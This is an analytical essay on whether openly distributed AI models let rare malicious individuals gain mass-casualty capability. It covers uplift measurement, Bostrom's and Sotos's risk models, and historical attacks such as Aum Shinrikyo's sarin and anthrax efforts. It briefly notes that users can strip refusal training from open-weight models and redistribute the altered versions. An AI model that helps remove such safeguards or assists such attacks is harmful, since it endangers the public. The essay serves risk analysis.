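# Misuse of widely available AI by many individuals: does open distribution close the gap between intent and capability?

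## Intent, capability and open-weight models

The misuse of widely available AI involves private individuals and small groups who want to cause serious harm and can get hold of the same AI systems as everybody else. A person who wants to kill a great many people usually cannot, because it takes knowledge, practical skill, materials and the persistence to carry on after the first few failures, and very few people with the wish have all of these. Capable AI can supply some of what is missing, most obviously knowledge. If anyone can download such a system and run it privately, a lack of means may no longer hold these people back.

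Intent here means a settled wish to cause serious harm, and capability means everything a person needs to act on that wish. AI mainly affects capability. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study of volunteers doing lab work, treats an AI system's abilities as neutral in themselves and risky only through the intentions and actions of its users.

Knowledge is also only part of capability. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, points out that design information may not be the highest barrier to a chemical or biological weapon. Making the agent takes expertise and laboratory equipment, and the materials may be hard to get. So an AI system that explains things well could leave much of the gap between intent and capability open. It could close more of the gap in computer crime,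 where the whole act takes place on a computer.

### What publishing a model's weights means

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs on a huge body of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the file has most of what the developer paid to produce.

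To run the model, a user downloads the file, loads it into the memory of suitable processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and starts a program that uses the weights to generate replies to the user's text. After the download, the user needs no further contact with the developer. The user can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples they choose, which changes its weights.

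The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests through a website, an app or a program they write themselves. The developer can read the requests, filter the answers, close an account, or quickly replace the model for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and has none of these controls over copies on other people's machines. Users can also remove much of the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

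Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can remove a file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal is a real obstacle for casual users but does little to stop motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere.

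People use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, but open source implies that outsiders can see how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition requires. This omission hinders scientists who want to reproduce a model but hardly affects someone who wants to misuse one, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter it. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

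### Open, cheap and able to run at home

Discussions of open-weight AI tend to conflate three properties: the weights are public, the model costs little to use, and it runs on hardware an ordinary person owns. A model can have any one of these without the others.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in August 2026, is an open-weight model that hardly anyone could run at home. Its roughly 754 billion weights take up about 1,500 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the hardware listing *GLM-5.3* gives sixteen H200 data-centre GPUs as the minimum for running it at full precision. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced that chip at about $32,000, so the GPUs alone would cost about half a million dollars. A hosted version of the same model is cheap, at $1.40 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $4.40 per million output tokens.

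Storing each weight less precisely lowers the hardware cost somewhat. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that halving the precision of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024, cuts the memory for its weights from 810 to 405 gigabytes and the number of H100 GPUs needed from eleven to eight. Those eight GPUs would still cost $200,000.

Open models are also not always cheaper to use than closed ones. Most popular models, including closed ones, are free for limited use through a website. Publishing a model's weights does not reduce the cost of the computers needed to run it. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open models cost 60% as much as the leading closed model, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just raised its output prices two- to fivefold.

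Models that run on ordinary hardware are mostly small. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline, from a model stored on the phone. Among Hugging Face models that state their size, those with under one billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research. Download totals are therefore a bad guide to how far dangerous capability has spread. On the general index of ability that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores twenty-three points below it. These gaps were measured at one point in time and may change, since the best open-weight models of any size trail the closed frontier by only about four months on Epoch AI's estimate.

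The distinction matters for misuse because it determines who could notice it. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company still sends every request to that company's machines, and someone who rents GPUs needs an account with a cloud provider. Only someone who runs the model on their own hardware has no provider that could notice, and for the largest models that person has to be rich or belong to an organisation. Tse and colleagues therefore judge that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. They add that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. Those users would not need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves, but they would still need as many GPUs as the original model requires, unless somebody also offers the altered version as a service.

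### What open weights are good for

Developers and users have solid reasons to want public weights, and any proposal to restrict access has to account for what they would lose. A hospital or a law firm can protect privacy by running a model on its own premises, so that its records never pass to an outside company. Much of the research on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims far more thoroughly when they hold the model themselves.

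Open weights also let people who could never have afforded to train a model build products and compete. Small firms can adapt a strong model to legal drafting or medical notes, and speakers of minority languages can adapt one that a commercial developer would not have adapted for them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, include a wider spread of decision-making power among the benefits. Users are also independent of the supplier, because a local copy does not change or disappear when a company alters its product. Security teams value this when they need a model during an incident. Demand suggests that users value these benefits. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from one large routing service on which open-weight models rose from 7% of traffic in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

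Some of these benefits and the risk both arise because no supplier can monitor how an open-weight model is used or withdraw it. This protects a hospital that relies on the model, but also someone using it to plan a poisoning.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the usual measure of how much AI helps someone who means harm. It is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI, compared with using the other tools available. Suppose that 2% of people who attempt some task succeed with search engines and books, and that 4% succeed when they also have an AI model. The success rate has doubled, a rise of two percentage points, and 96% of attempts still fail. Writers on this subject tend to cite either the doubling or the two-point rise, depending on which suits their conclusion. Which figure matters depends on how many people try. With ten attempts, the expected number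 of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and most likely none succeeds either way. With ten thousand attempts, it rises from 200 to 400.

Effects of this size are hard to measure. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. With fifty in each group, the expected result is one success against two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This supports the advice in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* to record success at many points along the procedure, not just at the end. Invented details about the laboratory equipment also confused the volunteers in that study, so AI help can set a person back.

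The control group in these tests normally has internet access but no AI. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, notes that search engines now build AI into their results. A control group with a search engine may therefore be getting AI help, which would reduce the measured uplift even if the models had become more dangerous.

Leading organisations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term in relation to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, means the change in performance from one model version to the next.

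Marginal risk is a narrower idea. It is the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already make possible. In the example, AI raises the success rate from 2% to 4%. If a determined person could already reach 3% by coaxing help out of a closed model, the uplift from AI is still two percentage points, but publishing the new model's weights adds only one.

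Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that marginal risk was the right test, and noted that a release might also lower a given risk. The test has produced few results. Kapoor and colleagues judged the research then available insufficient to determine the size of the marginal risk, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called the added risk relative to closed models unclear.

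The test can also miss small increases that add up, a weakness described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If four releases each raise the success rate by half a percentage point, it goes from 2% to 4%, yet all four look acceptable if each developer compares its model only with the previous one.

### Five links

The argument that open distribution closes the gap between intent and capability depends on five claims. Enough people must have the intent and act on it. They must have access to a capable enough model, on terms they can meet and hardware they can use. Safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans) must fail to stop them. The model's help must then enable them to succeed in practice, with real materials or against real computer systems. Finally, defenders, who also have AI, must fail to prevent or contain the result.

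An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a harmful act, 2% of them succeed without AI, and defenders stop half of those successes, leaving 10 harmful events. Now suppose half of the 1,000 get access to a capable model, and half of those get past its safeguards. The success rate for these 250 people doubles to 4%, which adds five successes, and defenders stop half of them. The total rises from 10 to 12.5, an increase of 25% rather than 100%, because only a quarter of the people got the model's help.

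Open weights push the probabilities of the two middle links, having access and getting past safeguards, toward 1. If all 1,000 people have an unguarded model, the total is 20. A small improvement in defence can lower the total. In the 12.5 case, stopping 60% of successes instead of 50% brings it back to 10, because better defence applies to every attempt, not only the assisted ones.

A weakness in any link therefore weakens the argument, and a link that fails completely defeats it, however strong the other four are. The weak link may differ between kinds of harm, since making a pathogen requires a laboratory, unlike making a fake image. A count of events also doesn't measure how severe they are. If a single success could kill millions of people, the risk would deserve attention even if the numbers in the chain were very small.

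## Why wide access could turn rare malice into a large risk

The fear that technology will let individuals kill on the scale of armies is older than modern AI, and its best-known early statement is Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared twentieth-century weapons with three technologies he expected to shape the twenty-first century: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule). Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. He argued that the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

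Joy also worried that a small group could cause harm on a very large scale with an engineered organism because, unlike a bomb, it can reproduce. Another concern was that companies were developing these tools for sale, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in laboratories they could close off. He thought the world had been lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign in the United States, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

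Joy thought the breakthrough behind molecular factories was quite likely within 20 years, and it has not happened. "Knowledge alone" is also an overstatement for biology, which still requires a laboratory. The remark about Kaczynski holds up better because it doesn't depend on any particular invention. How much harm a malicious person does depends partly on which skills that person happens to have, and a machine that supplied the missing skills would reduce the role of chance.

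### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagined that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a certain way, had been enough.

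Bostrom imagines that Szilard had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from metal and glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea, and to persuade them not to publish he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed every physics department, but the banned physicists would have tried to work out the reason. Nobody could have confiscated all the metal and glass. Bostrom concludes that the secret would have come out, and that extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see the result would then have destroyed many cities.

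Bostrom's explanation rests on three features of the present world, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. First, states cannot reliably intercept every individual or small group preparing something that almost everyone condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Third, human motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He calls it a Type-1 vulnerability when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

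Even attacks that are hard to carry out can threaten civilisation if a single one is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years. Devastating civilisation with the nuclear devices would take hundreds of separate attackers, though they need not coordinate or even know of one another, while one successful attack with the pathogen would be enough.

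Bostrom uses the law of large numbers to argue that if many people could do this, some will. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so a large enough population will contain people who do. The law doesn't determine how small that chance is. If it is one in a million, a world of eight billion people would contain about 8,000 people who want to do this. If it is one in 100 billion, the expected number is 0.08, so there is probably nobody. Bostrom calls the chance "small but appreciable" and points to malicious hackers as people with similar motives, but accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon.

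The motives Bostrom lists are also broader than his definition of the apocalyptic residual. An extortionist who threatens one city usually wants to survive, and would have little use for a pathogen that kills billions. Easy nukes would therefore attract more people than an easy doomsday virus, although the virus would need only one user. Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

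### Ability and motive

In the "easy nukes" scenario, physics makes mass destruction easy for everyone. AI could have a similar effect by making hard tasks easier for people who lack training. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this version of the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suggests that people who are able to kill on a large scale may be less likely than average to want to. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a biological weapon.

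Amodei worries that AI will break this correlation by guiding the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. In his scenario, people rent the AI from companies that can still refuse to help, a safeguard that a downloaded open-weight model would lack.

Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which is an obvious difficulty for the claim that ability and malice are negatively correlated. Amodei answers that this is what one would expect if attacks are hard, because the people who succeed will be skilled even if malice is rare among skilled people. This point about selection is sound, but it shows only that educated terrorists are compatible with a negative correlation, not that the correlation exists, and the essay doesn't measure it. Amodei's main support is a comparison with crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings,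 which people with the motive and few skills do commit.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that AI may make an attack possible without making anyone want to carry it out. Biological weapons may infect the attacker, they do not fit the military fantasies of many violent people, and they are hard to aim. Even with an AI's guidance, months of careful work may demand more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei also notes that mass murderers seem to follow fashions, since serial killing was more common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

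Amodei calls this flimsy protection, because a fashion can change for no reason and because ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers spend a long time preparing. He also says that the motive only has to appear once. That is a strong reply if one attack could kill millions, but it leaves open how long it would be before an attack happened. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as the means are widely available, but expects the risk to build up across millions of people and a few years.

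### A calculation with invented numbers

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that a billion people use AI. One in a million of them, or 1,000 people, has the intent to commit mass murder. One in 100,000, or 10,000 people, has the ability. If intent and ability are independent, the expected number of people with both is:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01

There is only about a 1% chance that any of the 1,000 people with the intent also has the ability. If everyone gains the ability, all 1,000 can act on their intent. That is 100,000 times the expected number before, although nobody has become more malicious. If 1% of them persist and succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 10.

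A negative correlation of the kind Amodei describes lowers only the initial number of people with both intent and ability. If ability is ten times rarer among people with the intent, that number starts at 0.001 instead of 0.01, but it still rises to 1,000 once everyone is capable. The correlation also makes a history with few attacks less reassuring, because it may mean that the people who wanted to attack couldn't, rather than that few people wanted to. The correlation would still give some protection if AI helped only people who were already nearly capable, such as biology graduates, since most of them also have careers to lose.

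This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 1% persist and succeed. A rate that is plausible for trained virologists, who have already shown years of patience, may be far too high for newly capable people, who have not. If the rate is one in 10,000, the expected number of attacks falls from 10 to 0.1, and the chance of any success is about 10%. The estimate also assumes that everyone gains the ability, which is an equally strong assumption because advice supplies only part of it.

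### Sotos's survival formula

The calculation above leaves out time, but ten successes in a year are a very different risk from ten in a century. The physician John Sotos (2018) built a model that includes time in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and he suggested that they tend to destroy themselves soon after they learn to engineer living things.

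Suppose that N people or groups have the means to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any one year. P covers every reason, including folly and accident. The chance that one of them does nothing for a year is 1 − P. If they act independently, the chance that all N do nothing for y years is (1 − P) raised to the power N × y. Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, the point at which civilisation is as likely to have ended as not (ln is the natural logarithm):

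median survival in years = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, the median time until civilisation ends is close to 0.69 divided by N × P, so ten times as many capable people cut it to a tenth. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), a later paper, uses the formula to compare human attackers with a superintelligent machine. With P at one in a million, it gives a median of 231 years for 3,000 capable people and 23 years for 30,000. With 3,000 people, the chance that civilisation has ended reaches 5% after about 17 years.

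Sotos chose one in a million as an example value for P, which nobody has measured, and thinks it is probably too low for people who know how to end civilisation. He used the number of people who wrote scientific articles on genetic techniques as a rough substitute for N. About 180,000 people wrote five or more between 2008 and 2015, which gives a median civilisation lifespan of 3.8 years at the same P. He accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms. A civilisation with those values would have had about a one-in-four chance of lasting the eight years since he published the model. Our civilisation's survival is weak evidence that N or P was lower.

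The invented figures from the previous calculation give an even more extreme result. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance of success every year, and every success ended civilisation, the median time until civilisation ended would be 25 days. Very few attacks that would ordinarily count as successful would end civilisation, so the formula is a poor guide to attacks that kill hundreds or thousands of people.

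### Changing the assumptions

N should include only people who have what Sotos calls the "full stack", meaning they can make or obtain the weapon and deliver enough of it. By this standard, he puts N for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the designs are comparatively well known. An AI model that explains a design therefore adds nobody to N unless the user can also get the materials and do the practical work. If one in a hundred of the 180,000 authors had the full stack, N would be 1,800 and the median would rise from 3.8 years to 385.

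Sotos also assumes that every attack works. If only one in a hundred did, the median for 3,000 people would be about 23,000 years instead of 231. The model leaves out the effects of failed attacks, which might frighten governments into taking better precautions or give other people the idea.

People may not act independently, and some forms of dependence lengthen survival. If an attack takes a team of five, 3,000 people can form at most 600 teams, and the median survival time rises to 1,155 years. A war or political crisis may also prompt many people to attack at once. Suppose that nobody attacks in an ordinary year, but each year has a one-in-100 chance of a crisis, when each of the 3,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking. Average P is still one in a million, yet the median is 267 years, because attacks bunch together and civilisation can only end once. Dependence on the same AI model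 could have a similar effect, since an error in one crucial step would make everyone who followed its advice fail. Bunching is much less reassuring for smaller attacks, because each one adds to the toll and the first may inspire others.

N and P would also change over time. Sotos shows that if N grows steadily at a rate r per year, a median of T years shortens to ln(1 + rT)/r. Growth of 2% a year cuts 231 years to 86. If N doubled every year, the median would be a little over seven years, by which time N would have grown from 3,000 to nearly half a million. Such growth could not last long, but software could spread a skill much faster than universities do. Better defences would lengthen the median. Sotos counts them as a reduction in N, because a person whose weapon no longer works has lost the means to attack.

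The least realistic assumption is that everyone has the same P. Sotos shows that, for a given average, unequal values make survival less likely. If two people each have a 50% chance of attacking this year, the chance that neither does is 25%. If one is certain to attack and the other certain not to, the average is still 50%, but the chance of survival is zero.

Sotos finds that inequality in P matters only when somebody's P exceeds about 10%. If one person out of 3,000 carried the entire risk, with P at 0.3% and everybody else's at zero, the median would fall only from 231.0 years to 230.7. The extreme case is a person who acquires the skills in order to end civilisation, whose P is close to 1. Such people have had to get through years of training without giving up or changing their minds. An AI that shortened the training would make this kind of person more likely to exist, and a single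 one would add more risk than thousands of ordinary biologists. In Sotos's example of 2,755 very rich people or families, the median is 251 years if each has a P of one in a million. If one of them has a 15% chance per year, the median drops to 4.2 years, mostly because the total risk is so much higher.

Sotos also describes his results as a best case for any given average P. That is true when P varies between people, but not when everyone shares the same P and its value is uncertain. If P is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, the average is still one in a million, but with 3,000 people the chance of surviving 231 years is 62.5%, not 50%. Since the true value of P is unknown, a single figure such as 231 years is best treated as an illustration of the formula, not as a forecast.

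### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The formula shows what would follow if N were growing, but it gives no reason to think that N is growing. The economist Robin Hanson raised this doubt in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 response to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias. Many people in the technology world were saying that guns, bombs, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

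He added two observations in support. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg looked at an index of the lethality of weapons through history and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

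This is evidence against the idea that individuals grew steadily more dangerous up to 2018, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump. In the easy nukes story, the record of damage by individuals would have looked flat until somebody tried the glass and the battery. A flat record therefore fits a safe world and a vulnerable one equally well, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Showing that AI is now raising N requires evidence from AI itself, such as trials that measure uplift.

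In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, but still thinks people should take it seriously. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, told the American leadership that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without a good deal of then-recent physics, it was hard to believe that someone could destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of inert material, each small enough for one person to carry. Today's experts could be missing a similar possibility.

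Nielsen was also surprised by how little energy a nuclear weapon requires. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000. A first bomb is expensive because the materials and engineering are difficult, and the energy requirement doesn't guarantee that every route to such an explosion must be expensive. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor thought that a crude device would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium. This example supports both sides, because the design was a weak barrier, as Joy would have predicted, but the material is still hard to get.

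An easy method of mass destruction could exist even though none has ever occurred by accident. Nielsen points out that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years. A person who understands the underlying science can search in the right place. The lack of accidents therefore becomes weaker evidence against such a method as science improves, and would be weaker still if AI did much of the searching.

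These are good reasons not to dismiss the hypothesis, but they don't show that an easy method exists. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) goes further. He calls such methods "recipes for ruin": simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. He believes that people will probably discover some if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would speed their discovery. He acknowledges that he doesn't argue for this in detail. In his experience, belief in such recipes depends heavily on training, and physicists and chemists are more inclined than economists to think that there are dangerous surprises left in nature.

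Nielsen also stresses that how dangerous a recipe is depends on the world in which someone uses it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune. The order of inventions matters too, since a missile is less of a threat to a country that built a working shield first.

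## How many people would try, and how they behave

Sotos's formula depends on how many people could end civilisation and how likely each is to try, and nobody has measured either number. Police forces and researchers count violence that has happened or nearly happened, which gives some idea of how many people are willing to kill strangers, but little idea of how many would kill on a much larger scale if they could.

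The FBI counts "active shooter" incidents, in which somebody tries to kill people in a populated place. It recorded 48 in the United States in 2023, about one for every 7 million residents, and 24 in 2024, about one for every 14 million. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024. Of these, 34 were completed, five failed, and the authorities foiled 19.

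Biological attacks are far rarer. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) found 33 between 1970 and 2019 in a database of more than 200,000 terrorist incidents. They killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one campaign in Oregon in 1984, when followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to keep people from voting in a local election, probably without intending to kill anyone. Very few groups have made a sustained effort to get weapons that could kill thousands. The usual examples are Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

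The two American rates are a poor basis for estimating the number of attackers worldwide. Applied to eight billion people, they give roughly 1,130 and 560 attackers a year. But guns are unusually easy to get in the United States, many shooters target particular people or a particular workplace, and the rate halved in a year. Very few of these attackers have shown any interest in causing a plague.

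### Why past attempts are a poor guide

The counts also miss people who wanted to do something worse but thought it impossible. In 1972 police in Chicago arrested two college students, Allen Schwandner and Steven Pera, who had grown typhoid bacteria and planned to put them in the water supply. Their original plan was to kill most of humanity and repopulate the world with a chosen few, but they settled for something they thought they could manage. A database would list this as a local poisoning plot, although their original aim probably fits Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as well as any known case does.

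Believing that something is possible can also create interest in doing it. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. If the same happens with AI, its reputation could lead to more attempts before any model is much help, and many of those early attempts would fail.

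Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They propose that some people write and refine catastrophic scenarios, and that others estimate the likelihood and damage as an insurer would. This helps with events that nobody has thought of, but it helps less with estimating how many people would release a plague, because an insurer has no better data on that than anyone else.

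*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks down the expected harm of catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the severity of a successful attempt. It examines how wars that don't involve the great powers would change each of these as AI spreads, and expresses less confidence in its conclusions about the rate of attempts than in those about the chance of success. The same difference makes sense for AI misuse in general, because researchers can test whether AI makes volunteers more successful at a task but have no comparable test of how many people outside the study would attempt it.

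The number of people who would try may also change. Amodei worries that advances in biology could allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would attract killers who do not want a weapon that kills at random. *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI may itself create the conditions in which political violence starts, partly by reordering labour markets. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, examines the anti-AI violence so far and how new terrorist causes emerge. But attacking a data centre out of fear of AI is very different from wanting to end civilisation, so more grievance need not mean more of the most dangerous people.

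### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what happens when people who want to kill on a huge scale also have money and scientists. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a yoga teacher who preached that the world was about to end. By 1995 he had around 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. Many followers gave the cult their savings and property, and it also ran businesses, including a chain of computer shops. Some estimates of its assets were as high as a billion dollars.

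Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, led the biological work. In 1990, after all the cult's candidates lost in a parliamentary election, members drove around the Tokyo area spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1992 Asahara took a party to Zaire, reportedly to look for the Ebola virus, but there is no good evidence that they found it. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of the cult's building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell. The geneticist Paul Keim and colleagues showed in 2001 that the bacteria matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which is nearly harmless to people.

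The chemical work went better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, made small quantities of the nerve agent sarin. The cult then built a plant to make it by the tonne, but the plant leaked and never worked as planned. In June 1994, members killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto by releasing sarin from a truck near the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult.

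On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the leaders had their stock destroyed. That March the leaders expected a police raid, so the chemists hurriedly made a new batch, which was impure. On 20 March five men carried it onto Tokyo subway trains in plastic bags and punctured the bags with sharpened umbrellas. Fourteen people died and thousands went to hospital. Purer sarin, spread more effectively, would have killed many more.

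The cult had enough money and intent to keep trying for five years, but in biology its members couldn't tell why they were failing. A competent adviser might have told Endo that he had the wrong strain, and people worry that AI could give this kind of help. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security that AI could speed up such groups' work by troubleshooting failed experiments. An adviser would have helped less with a leaking factory or an impatient leader. The cult also moved towards the weapon that worked, which suggests that a group free to choose its methods won't stay with biology for long unless it gets results.

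### Bruce Ivins and Theodore Kaczynski

Bruce Ivins had the skills Endo lacked. He was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, and the FBI concluded that he posted the anthrax letters that killed five people and infected 17 others in autumn 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later judged that the genetic evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, he already had expertise, equipment and a dangerous strain at work, so an AI model could have added little. The main limit on the number of deaths would then have been his choice of method. He used the post, anthrax doesn't spread from person to person the way flu does, and the first letters included an instruction to take penicillin.

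Joy was relieved that Kaczynski, a mathematician, had not studied molecular biology. Kaczynski was limited by both his skills and his preferences. He built his bombs by hand in a Montana cabin without electricity, and it took him seven years to kill anyone. He mostly targeted individuals he associated with modern technology. He had the patience for a long and difficult project, so he is the sort of person an AI biology tutor could help most, but he hated advanced technology and might well have refused to use one.

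### Would unskilled attackers bother?

Amodei's best objection to his own argument was that most disturbed people would lack the patience for months of laboratory work, or would prefer guns and bombs. Aum and Kaczynski were patient, but they are weak evidence against this objection because people who give up early don't become famous cases.

Terrorists' choice of weapons supports the objection. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that they have historically favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that frightening stories about high technology helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s. The 9/11 hijackers used small knives. But the anthrax letters, which followed within weeks, showed that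 simple weapons were not the only threat.

Attackers' preference for cheap, reliable weapons protects people from biological attacks now because pathogens are still hard to produce. If AI made a pathogen as easy to produce as a pipe bomb, that preference would no longer protect anyone. Dynamite was a sophisticated invention in 1867, yet the same article counts it among the developments from which modern terrorism grew.

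Amodei replied that a rare motive only has to arise once. Aum suggests that it already has, and that one occurrence wasn't enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a patient group with Aum's ambitions appears every ten years on average. If each has a 1% chance of success, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,000 years. If AI raises that chance to 50%, the wait falls to 20 years, even though such groups appear no more often. Amodei's point is therefore a good reason not to rely on the absence of motive, but the amount of danger depends on how much AI improves the odds of success, which has more to do with laboratory work than with psychology.

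### Attacks in which the attacker consulted AI

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck as it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. He had used ChatGPT, a closed model. An unsigned brief by the Black Eagle Group (2026) lists his questions as being about planning and procurement, such as legal limits and the speed of bullets. OpenAI said the answers were already public. A trained soldier could almost certainly have done the same with a search engine.

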